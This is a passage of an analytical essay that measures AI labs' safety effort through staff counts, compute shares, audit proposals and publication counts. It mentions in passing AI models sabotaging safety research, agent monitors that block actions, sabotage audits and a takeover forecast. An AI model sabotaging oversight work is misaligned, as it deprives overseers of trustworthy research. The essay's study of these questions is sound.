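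Only Google DeepMind's growth rates come from people who know exactly who is on the team. Its team on risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, grew 39% in 2023 and 37% in early 2024, for a total of 90% in under 20 months. The team had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, which implies about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023.

In the comments under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a team member said that the growth rates used a specific but arbitrary boundary, and that other boundaries would probably give similar rates. The rates may still include some regrouping, because the team took its present form over the same period, with one half working on alignment and the other on the company's frontier safety policy and its tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who moved from elsewhere in Google would count as growth in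 the team without adding to Google's safety effort.

Calculating an elasticity also requires the lab's total staff at both dates, and no matching public series exists. The team's share of the lab rose if the lab grew by less than 90%, and fell if it grew by more. If the lab grew by half, the elasticity was about 1.6, and if it tripled, about 0.6. Google also merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023, which immediately made the lab much bigger without any hiring driven by a boom.

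The team grew by 39% in the year that began with Google announcing 12,000 job cuts. This is some evidence that safety researchers aren't always among the first to lose their jobs when a company cuts costs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Google was rushing to catch up with ChatGPT that same year, and a team of about 20 people costs it very little.

The team has published no growth rates since August 2024. Shah wrote in early 2025 that the company had continually supported the team's growth since 2016, and that its biggest shortage by far was people. He estimated that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to about 25%, would do roughly ten times as much good as increasing compute by the same percentage.

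He thought that once growth passed 25%, an extra person could do more harm than good if the growth came quickly enough. That is a reason to expect a low elasticity in a very fast boom, even at a company that wants more safety research. Anthropic more than tripled its staff in 2023, and few research teams could triple in a year without a lot of confusion. But a shortage of people can mean that too few good candidates apply, that managers approve too few positions, or that capability teams hire the same candidates first. The boom would be less to blame in the first case, though still partly responsible, because a boom also raises the salaries that rivals offer.

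### Working backwards from company totals

Total headcounts are available for Anthropic and OpenAI at two dates, but there are no comparable safety headcounts. One can instead calculate how small the safety staff must have been at the first date for its share of the total not to have fallen by the second.

Anthropic grew by a factor of 23.5, from 85 employees at the start of 2023, by The Information's count, to roughly 2,000 in February 2026, by Olson's. If 120 of the roughly 170 safety people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked at Anthropic, the share of its staff working on safety would have held steady or risen only if it had started with five safety people or fewer. That is implausibly few for a company that former OpenAI staff founded out of concern about safety, and that had a safety team before it had a product. Even if all 373 people in Olson's count had worked at Anthropic, the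 share would have held steady with only 16 safety people at the start.

The safety share of Anthropic's staff has almost certainly fallen since 2023. The number of safety staff has almost certainly risen, because 120 is more people than the whole company employed then. The elasticity of safety staff with respect to total staff would be about 0.8 if Anthropic started with 10 safety staff, about 0.6 if it started with 20, and about 0.35 if it started with 40. These figures are rough because the 120 is itself a guess and the lower estimate of Anthropic's total staff, 1,500, would raise them all slightly.

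The same calculation is less conclusive for OpenAI. The company grew twelvefold, from 375 employees in February 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026. If it now has 200 safety people, it would have needed 17 or fewer in early 2023 for their share of staff not to have fallen. It probably had more than 17 under any definition broad enough to find 200 today, but that is a judgment rather than a count. The calculation also leaves out changes between those dates. Nearly half of the staff who had focused on AGI safety had left by August 2024, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), so the elasticity for that group may well have been negative in a year when the company grew.

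An elasticity between 0 and 1 would be expected when a research group turns into a business, whether or not the business deprives its safety researchers of resources. Telling these two cases apart would require safety staff as a fraction of researchers, which none of the counts provide.

Total headcount also keeps changing. By November 2026, Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. If it had 120 people working on safety in February, it would have needed 300 by November to keep the same share.

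### Growth outside the labs

A boom could also draw people into safety research elsewhere, at universities, non-profits and government institutes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The number doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from about 100 to about 500. The three big labs employed only 85 of the 2025 technical staff, or about one in seven.

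Over roughly the same years, the combined staff of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fourteenfold, from 460 to 6,500. The technical safety field as a whole grew far more slowly. Taken at face value, its elasticity with respect to the two companies' staff was about 0.26.

There are several reasons to distrust these growth figures. The 2025 search found organizations that the 2022 search may have missed, and commenters named still more. One commenter, Ben, argued that the census measures how many people work at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and leaves out many academics who do the same research under another name. The compiler agreed. If the number of missing academics has grown, the field has grown faster than the census shows. In the other direction, the census lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

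The compiler also fitted a curve to the data and found that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year. The series holds each organization's staff constant, so this figure measures how quickly people start new safety organizations, weighted by how large those organizations are today. It can't capture hiring at existing organizations. If a boom led Anthropic to double its safety team, for example, the figure wouldn't show that growth.

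### What companies are hiring for

Job openings can indicate where a company is heading. Denain and Hutcheson examined openings for the research organization Epoch AI and found that sales and related jobs had grown within a year from under a fifth of the total to 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, and were now the largest category at both. Much of the increase came from jobs for technical staff who help customers use AI, which rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

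The study has no category for safety. Safety researchers would presumably fall under research, but a specialist in user abuse or an engineer building a monitoring system might fall under any category.

OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which made up 3% of the total, so it had about 700 openings altogether. About 50 of these, or 7%, were in research. To keep safety at 4.4% of staff, about 31 of the 700 would have to be safety jobs. So either well over half of the research openings were for safety, or a good number of safety jobs were in other categories, or safety's share of staff was about to fall.

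The reliability of this evidence depends on how many people each advertisement brings in. OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish, which meant adding about 3,500 people in nine months. With about 700 openings, each advertisement would have to produce around five hires on average, unless OpenAI kept posting new ones, which it surely did. The number will vary between advertisements, though, and if research advertisements tend to bring in more people than sales advertisements do, the vacancy counts understate research hiring.

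A rising share of sales jobs also doesn't mean that a company is hiring fewer researchers. If Anthropic's openings doubled over the year, its sales openings nearly quadrupled, but all its other openings combined still rose by about two thirds. The vacancies reasonably suggest that these companies are becoming sales organizations, but they are poor evidence that sales is taking anything away from safety.

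If OpenAI grows to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 as planned, it would need about 355 people working on safety to match its March share. If the number stayed at 200, the share would fall to 2.5%. Repeating Olson's count with the same rules would show which outcome was closer, and would be the first real measurement at a frontier lab of the elasticity of safety staffing with respect to total headcount.

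### When AI does the research

Even a careful repeat of the count would miss the growing part of safety work that AI agents do. When Google DeepMind's safety team advertised for new members in July 2026, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that, in judging engineering skill, they mostly cared how productive an applicant would be with strong coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves. Applicants could use agents in every engineering interview, and the team expected most of those who chose not to would fail. In their summary of the team's research, Shah and Farquhar also describe agents that report to researchers how a new technique has changed a model's behavior, and an automated system that audits models for sabotage and looks for the cause when it finds some.

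If agents take over much of this work, a lab could do far more safety research without hiring anyone, so a fall in the share of its staff working on safety would be weak evidence that its safety effort had shrunk.

AI agents will probably help most with problems that researchers already know how to measure, because agents can try many methods against a score. It is less clear how much they help where there is no score yet, such as working out whether a model would behave differently once it had real power. AI labor may therefore shift safety research toward measurable problems, much as bonuses shift employees toward measurable work.

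One can extend the measure of safety effort to include this labor:

S = H + q·A

Headcounts measure only H, the number of people working on safety. They leave out A, the AI labor assigned to safety, expressed as the number of human researchers it could replace in capability research. They also leave out q, which is how much more or less productive that AI labor is on safety than on capability research.

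The value of q could be higher or lower than 1, the natural assumption. Agents might do better at safety research if it involved more routine tests than capability research does, and worse if capability research more often had a clear score to aim at. A model that sabotaged safety research would also lower q, and the lab might not notice.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on safety, and agents that could do the work of another 4,000 capability researchers. It assigns 5% of its agents to safety, the same share as its people. If the agents are as productive at safety work as at capability work (q = 1), safety gets 5% of all research effort. If they are half as productive at safety work (q = 0.5), it gets about 3%, even though the lab still assigns 5% of its people and agents to safety.

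A count of staff would put safety at 5% in both cases, and so would a record of agent time, unless someone also checked what the agents produced. A manager who assumed agents were as good at safety as at capabilities would credit the lab with 200 extra safety researchers when it had in effect gained 100.

Headcounts can also understate a lab's safety effort. Suppose the same lab cut its safety staff from 50 to 40 but doubled safety's share of the agents to 10%. Even with q at 0.5, its safety effort would rise from the equivalent of 150 people to 240, although its safety headcount would fall by a fifth. Agents need computing power rather than salaries, so safety's share of their labor depends on how managers divide the lab's computing power.

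## How much computing power and money safety gets

The public knows very little about how labs divide their compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to safety, in wording that was easy to misread. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety research had used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The same month Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, described the pledge as 20% of the company's compute resources, omitting both "secured to date" and the four-year period.

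Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*, then reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about six people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter and gave the team far less than the pledge implied. Between budgets, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

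OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied publicly to Leike, who had complained of "struggling for compute". They wrote that OpenAI must keep raising its safety work to "match the stakes of each new model". They also said they would emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to make later ones safe. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes don't address the 20%.

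In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a more precise number in their New Yorker investigation of Altman, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* According to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew, they reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Altman told them that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Farrow and Marantz also discussed the article on a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

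Kahn's sources were anonymous, apparently mostly sympathetic to the team, and may have included some of the people who later talked to The New Yorker. But they agreed on the main point, and they spoke even though some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The team very likely got much less compute than the public had been led to expect.

It is less certain that the boom was to blame, because Kahn documents the refusals but not whether products got the chips instead. Five of his sources said that access worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so office politics removed the one person with enough influence to defend the team's allocation. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the beginning, which fits better with general competition for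 chips.

The team finished with about 25 people, roughly 3% of the 770 who worked at OpenAI at the end of 2023. Giving them a fifth of the company's compute would have been a huge concession from everyone else who wanted chips, and 25 people may not have been able to use that much well. But their repeated requests suggest that they could at least have used more than they had. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, Shah thought the safety team was mainly short of people.

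### What the pledge was worth as OpenAI grew

The pledge covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose the company's total compute was C in the first year and tripled annually. The tripling is an assumption, not a figure from OpenAI. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about a 3.3-fold increase per year. That record tracks the largest site in the world rather than any one company's total compute.

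If OpenAI spread 0.2C evenly over four years, the team would get 0.05C each year. That is 5% of total compute in the first year but only 1.7% in the second, when the total is 3C. The table shows safety's share of each year's compute under all three readings. In the back-loaded one, the team gets 0.02C in each of the first three years and 0.14C in the fourth.

| Year | Total compute | 0.2C every year | 0.05C every year | Back-loaded |
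|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 3C | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 9C | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 27C | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's total compute over the four years would be 40C, so a pledge of 0.2C is 0.5% of it. A 20% share of the total would be 8C, forty times as much. Even if compute only doubled each year, the evenly spread pledge would fall from 5% of OpenAI's compute in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth.

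Such a pledge has an elasticity of zero, in the terms used for headcounts. It sets a minimum for safety compute but doesn't raise that minimum as the company's total compute grows. It also gives managers a reason to delay providing the compute, because the same 0.05C takes up 5% of the company's chips in the first year but less than 0.2% in the fourth. A safety team can't wait so easily, because the models it is supposed to make safe arrive in the meantime.

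The Superalignment team existed only during the first year of the pledge. Its reported 1% to 2% was far below both 20% and 5%, but on schedule under the back-loaded reading. That reading can't do much for OpenAI's reputation, because the company disbanded the team long before most of the compute was due. But the pledge runs until July 2027, and OpenAI made it to the effort, not only to the team. On the tripling assumption, OpenAI could deliver the entire 0.2C in the final year by giving safety 0.7% of that year's compute. It may already have delivered that amount through other safety work, though this would be better evidence of how little the pledge came to require than of OpenAI's priorities.

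A team's share of computing power also depends on the age of its chips. If OpenAI's oldest chips did a third as much work per hour as its average chip (an invented figure), a team with 2% of the chip-hours, all on the oldest chips, would have only about 0.7% of the computing power.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its figure on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well the company can oversee AI agents. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks compute to see where developers are concentrating their efforts, and because compute is among the easiest inputs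 to AI research to verify.

From July 13 to 20, 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For AI-driven research alone, safety's share was about 12%.

Anthropic defines safety research narrowly. The definition leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse. Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative for these reasons. It adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure all of its safety effort.

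That last point is fair, because someone studying how a model represents a lie may need only a few chips for several months, while a single training run can occupy a whole data center. The same objection applies to comparing 6% of compute with OpenAI's 4.4% of staff. It is weaker against comparisons over time, because the fact that safety research needs little compute doesn't explain why its share would fall from one year to the next.

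The 6% is also a share of research compute, not of all compute. Early in the year, at least 73% of all compute went to uses other than paying customers. If research took 73% in July, safety research had a little over 4% of all compute, slightly less than the 5% in Gan's baseline.

The 6% and 12% figures can also be used to estimate safety's share of the compute that AI-driven research didn't use. If AI-driven research used a quarter of all research compute, safety must have had about 4% of the remaining three quarters, because a quarter of 12% plus three quarters of 4% is 6%. AI-driven research can't have used more than half of all research compute, because 12% of that would be more than the 6% safety had overall.

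Safety's overall share of research compute can change over time as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. That figure measures tasks rather than compute, but the compute devoted to AI-driven research is presumably growing too. If it went from a quarter of research compute to half, while safety kept 12% of the AI-driven part and 4% of the rest, safety's overall share would rise from 6% to 8% even if no manager decided to give safety more.

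The 12% is also the nearest thing in public to a measure of how much of the agents' labor goes to safety.

Some safety work now takes a great deal of AI labor and very little human labor. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitors checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors check what agents have already done and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, but people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. The 6% probably leaves out much of the compute for this monitoring, because monitoring is protection rather than research.

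### What one week can show

A figure for one week can't show whether the boom has raised or lowered safety's share of computing power. Anthropic also gave a percentage without an amount, so we don't know how much computing power safety research got.

Safety's share of research compute probably also varies a lot from week to week. If safety uses a steady 6 units and all research uses 100, its share is 6%. The share drops to 4% in a week when a large training run pushes the total to 150 units, and rises to 10% in a quiet week of 60 units. A company could choose to publish the figure from a week when the share was high, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

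A second measurement would be much more useful than the first. If Anthropic tripled its research compute within a year and safety's share slipped to 5%, safety researchers would have two and a half times as much compute as before, and the elasticity of safety compute would be about 0.83. Averaging several weeks at each date would prevent one training run from producing the whole change.

Compute was also probably scarce during the July week. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than supply. If the cost of delay matters as much as it seems to in mining, safety should get a smaller share of compute in such a period than when chips are idle. Comparing safety's share at the same lab in both kinds of period would test this better than any figure available now.

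Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor measures like this one. For now, the figures are the company's own prototypes, and labs have no common method for producing comparable numbers. There seems to be no equivalent figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

### Safety in the accounts

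Anthropic's preparations for its stock market listing revealed much more about its finances, such as its revenue and its commitments to buy compute. None of these figures separates safety from other work, and the preparations don't seem to have revealed a safety budget or an official count of safety staff.

American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety, so a lab that doesn't publish its safety spending isn't necessarily being evasive. The lab could double or halve its safety budget, and its published accounts might look the same.

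At 6%, safety's share of every $10 billion that Anthropic spends on research compute would be about $600 million, if safety teams' chips cost the same as other teams'. At a hypothetical cost of $1 million per person per year, that would pay for 600 safety researchers for a year, more than the roughly 373 that Olson counted at four companies together. So at a large lab, the chips that safety researchers use may well cost more than the researchers do. In that case, a headcount would leave out most of the spending on safety and most of any cut to it.

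### Proposals for auditing compute

Outsiders could follow these changes if labs published such figures regularly and somebody checked them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has an interest in slowing capability research. He argues that a company can easily evade almost any limit on that research if it can do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

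A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how such a system might work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each record contains the hours and type of chip, who ran the job, and which code, data or model it used. If an AI agent started the job, the record points to that agent. Transcripts of customers' conversations go in only if the company is allowed to keep them.
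2. The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that help capability and those that don't, and estimate how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely errors and descriptions of about 30 projects that it classed as not advancing capability. It picks these at random, and the more compute a project uses, the greater its chance of selection.
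4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

They want companies to publish in documents where false reports carry penalties. The first would be the safety framework that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires from large developers. Later ones might include financial disclosures, where a misleading statement has more serious consequences.

Their example of a disclosure uses illustrative numbers. Capability research gets 64% of compute, other research 4%, serving customers 19%, safeguard classifiers 4%, and customer use that feeds back into training 2%. The remaining 7% is idle. Other research therefore gets 5.9% of all research compute, almost exactly Anthropic's figure for safety.

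Reports every two weeks would give researchers 26 observations a year for each company. Researchers could see whether safety's share fell before big launches, rose when new data centers opened, or moved with sales. They could also calculate elasticities that didn't depend on one unusual week.

However, the auditing might not be accurate enough for that. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That error is tolerable for enforcing a rule that cuts capability research from 64% of compute to 19%, but it is large for measuring safety research. If it means 6% of all compute, it exceeds the 4% that goes to other research, and even 6% of capability compute would be nearly as much as that 4%. Auditors could catch a lab breaking a limit on capability research and still not notice that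 it had cut its safety research in half.

Even without measurement error, a company might get around a limit on capability research by running experiments on somebody else's computers, or its staff might mislabel jobs without telling their leaders. Larsen and Dean say on their blog that they published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and that they aren't very confident in any given detail. They estimate that holding capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover.

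### Separating safety from capability research

The sorting in the second step is probably the hardest part. Training from human feedback began partly as safety research and then made chatbots worth buying. Debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, can help people supervise a model that knows more than they do, and can also produce more accurate answers. The same team may run both kinds of experiment on the same chips without knowing beforehand what each will be useful for.

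Dean and Larsen classify any work that improves capability as capability research, no matter how much it also helps safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly would rather classify harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and that would still slow progress if companies rearranged or renamed their work to get around it. They note that counting all of a company's work as capability research would meet both aims but leave no exempt compute for safety research or customers. They accept that the boundary will stay fuzzy.

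That preference makes sense for a speed limit, but the resulting measure understates safety effort. It leaves out mixed work and much of the work that needs little compute, which Westover and Sheffield treat as negligible. Policy research and theory, for example, hardly show up in a record of chip-hours. The exempt category can also include work that nobody would call safety, such as narrow product development. If a company moved chips from capability research to designing a better phone app, the exempt share might rise without any gain for safety.

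One advantage of a narrow definition of safety research is that it can reveal crowding out that a broad one would hide. Suppose a lab spends 6% of its research compute on work that helps only safety, 10% on work that helps both safety and capability, and 84% on capability alone. A boom then leads it to move a third of the pure safety compute into mixed projects with commercial value. Safety's share stays at 16% under a broad definition but falls from 6% to 4% under Anthropic's narrow one. Economic models give some reason to expect this kind of shift. Publishing the mixed category separately would let readers calculate both shares.

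## What share of company publications is about safety

Labs disclose little about their compute, but their publications are public and go back years. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a separate regression for each company, allowing safety's share to change gradually over time.

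The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and was most surprised by it, because people in AI safety generally think Anthropic does the most. Finke thinks someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by what they publish now might rank them equally.

The samples are small, and the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year. If half of a company's publications were about safety, the margin of error for the share in any one year would be about 34 percentage points for OpenAI, 20 for Anthropic and 9 for Google DeepMind. The regression is more precise because it also uses data from neighboring years, but it could easily miss a moderate change at OpenAI.

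The sites also list different kinds of items. Google DeepMind's index lists research papers, while the other two carry posts that the company chose to publicize. Finke thought Google DeepMind's share came closest to reflecting how its researchers spend their time, and that the decline in Anthropic's share might only mean that its capability side had become more vocal.

### What the count left out

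Readers soon pointed out that Finke's program didn't visit Anthropic's separate alignment site, where the company posts a lot of safety research that it doesn't publish elsewhere. This omission could explain much of Anthropic's decline. One reader had Claude list such posts and got 15 examples, including work on lie detection and on auditing models for hidden goals, and said there were many more. Finke agreed that a second version should include them.

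Nearly all of the 15 safety posts on the other site date from late 2024 or 2025, so leaving them out lowers Anthropic's recent safety share much more than its early share. This exaggerates the decline and could even make a steady share look like a falling one. Suppose 60% of Anthropic's early posts were about safety, and in a recent year the main site had 30 posts, 12 of them about safety. The share would appear to have dropped to 40%. Adding 15 safety posts from the other site makes it 27 out of 45, which is 60% again.

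Another objection was that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, while many still publish much of their safety work. This makes safety's share of publications higher than its share of research. If labs had always been equally secretive, this would have little effect on the direction of the trends, but if they have become more secretive about capabilities, all three trends are biased upward. The increases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could then come partly from secrecy, and the true decline at Anthropic could be steeper than the measured one. Finke replied that successful capability results should be published eventually, perhaps six months late. The reader who raised the objection thought only private data could settle the question.

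Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. This lowers its safety share compared with the other two companies, but it affects the trend only if the amount of science changes relative to everything else. If the lab held back papers on generative AI and kept publishing its science as before, safety's share would tend to fall for reasons unrelated to safety, and the slight increase Finke found would be an underestimate. Secrecy about capabilities has the opposite effect, so the direction of the overall error is unclear for this company.

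### Growth at the big conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a much larger sample, all 55,794 papers that the leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

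| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than 15-fold, while the conferences grew about 2.5-fold. Safety research in the field as a whole therefore grew much faster than other research, with an elasticity of about 3.

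Most of this growth happened outside the companies. The study searched the full texts of about 2,300 papers for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and found a connection in about 600. In 2026, 150 of 954 papers (16%) had one, compared with about a third in the earlier years combined. Many of the organizations on the list aren't companies. MATS, a training program for safety researchers, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Quebec research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

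The labs' share is larger if a paper needs only one affiliated author to count. Google DeepMind then appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If none of those papers were shared, they would add up to 232, or about a tenth of the total, though the study estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google among the three biggest producers of AI safety articles, with Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, so a company can be one of the largest contributors and still produce a small share of the field's research.

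So the rising share of safety papers at conferences is compatible with crowding out inside the labs. A boom gives academics more capable models to study and more reason to worry about them, regardless of how it affects a company's own safety researchers. Determining whether the labs' safety research kept up with their growth would require yearly counts of their conference papers, both on safety and on other topics.

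Conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of labs' work, since much safety work comes out as blog posts, reports or preprints. The study found only nine papers on control (preventing harm from a model even if it has goals its developers didn't intend) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study them). Anthropic's alignment site covers model organisms, so a lab could do much more of this work without adding a paper to the table.

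### Earlier counts of company papers

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, studied companies' research on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI. They noted that little was understood about how far companies engage in this work, which their title describes as narrow in both depth and breadth.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They didn't count the companies' other papers, so there is no share to compare with Finke's. What they do provide is a breakdown by topic:

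- 31 papers on better ways of training models from human feedback
- 19 on interpretability, roughly two thirds of them from Anthropic
- 10 on robustness, which means behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs
- 9 on testing for dangerous properties
- 11 on everything else, with none on control or on risks from AI systems interacting with each other

The largest category also has the clearest commercial value, as one would expect if companies favor safety research that improves their products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little commercial incentive to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or designs that are safe from the start. But a single total covering 31 months can't show whether the boom caused this pattern.

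Their count, like Finke's, relied partly on how the companies organize their own websites, but it made Google DeepMind look worse, whereas Finke's made Anthropic look worse. In the comments under a post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that the count had missed about half of the lab's interpretability papers. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website. The count included Anthropic's informal research updates, because Anthropic labeled them as papers on its website, but left out similar Google DeepMind posts.

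The meaning of "safety" has also shifted. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 papers on training from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. By then the method was standard practice and no longer a safety topic. Counting all of these papers as safety research makes the field appear to grow enormously. If the count drops them partway through the period, researchers appear to be leaving safety even if the same people are doing the same work.

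Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing companies with universities, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and privacy. After dividing credit among co-authors, they put the share at 16% for five companies and 12% for six American universities. A second set of totals in their tables gives 20% and 14%, so the companies' share is higher either way.

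Within the companies' safety research, alignment and testing before release grew, while work on ethics and bias came to be done almost entirely by academics. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms after release, such as medical advice, misinformation or persuasion, compared with 6% at universities. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicize the harm its product does, and the companies' preoccupation with catastrophic risks from future models. If they are right about the second cause, other safety research displaced some of the ethics research, and capability research doesn't explain all of the decline.

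### Secrecy

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. According to the text quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which modern language models are built on. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, the lab replied that deciding early what is publishable avoids wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

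Companies may also withhold safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says, citing the same report, that the lab held back research showing Google's models performing worse than others, and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Delaney and colleagues say companies may have good reason to keep robustness research private, because it could help attackers, whereas interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish. Finke writes that some safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder than before to get resources or permission to publish.

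The effect of the new rules is hard to see in the totals. Strauss and colleagues found that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suspected secrecy and the lab's shift toward products. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot to protect, even though the big conferences accepted 35% more papers that year, so the database was probably missing recent work. Secrecy may still explain part of Google DeepMind's steeper fall.

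The effect on safety's share is simple to write down. Let p_S be the fraction of safety research that a lab publishes, and p_C the fraction of its other research that it publishes. Then

published ratio = true ratio × (p_S / p_C)

where each ratio is the amount of safety research divided by the amount of other research. The table applies this to an invented lab.

| Situation | Safety's share of research | Safety research published | Other research published | Safety's share of publications |
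|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| More secrecy, mostly about capabilities | 10% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| The same secrecy, safety's share halved | 5% | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| More secrecy, mostly about safety | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

In the third row, the lab halves safety's share of its research, but safety's share of its publications rises by more than two thirds.

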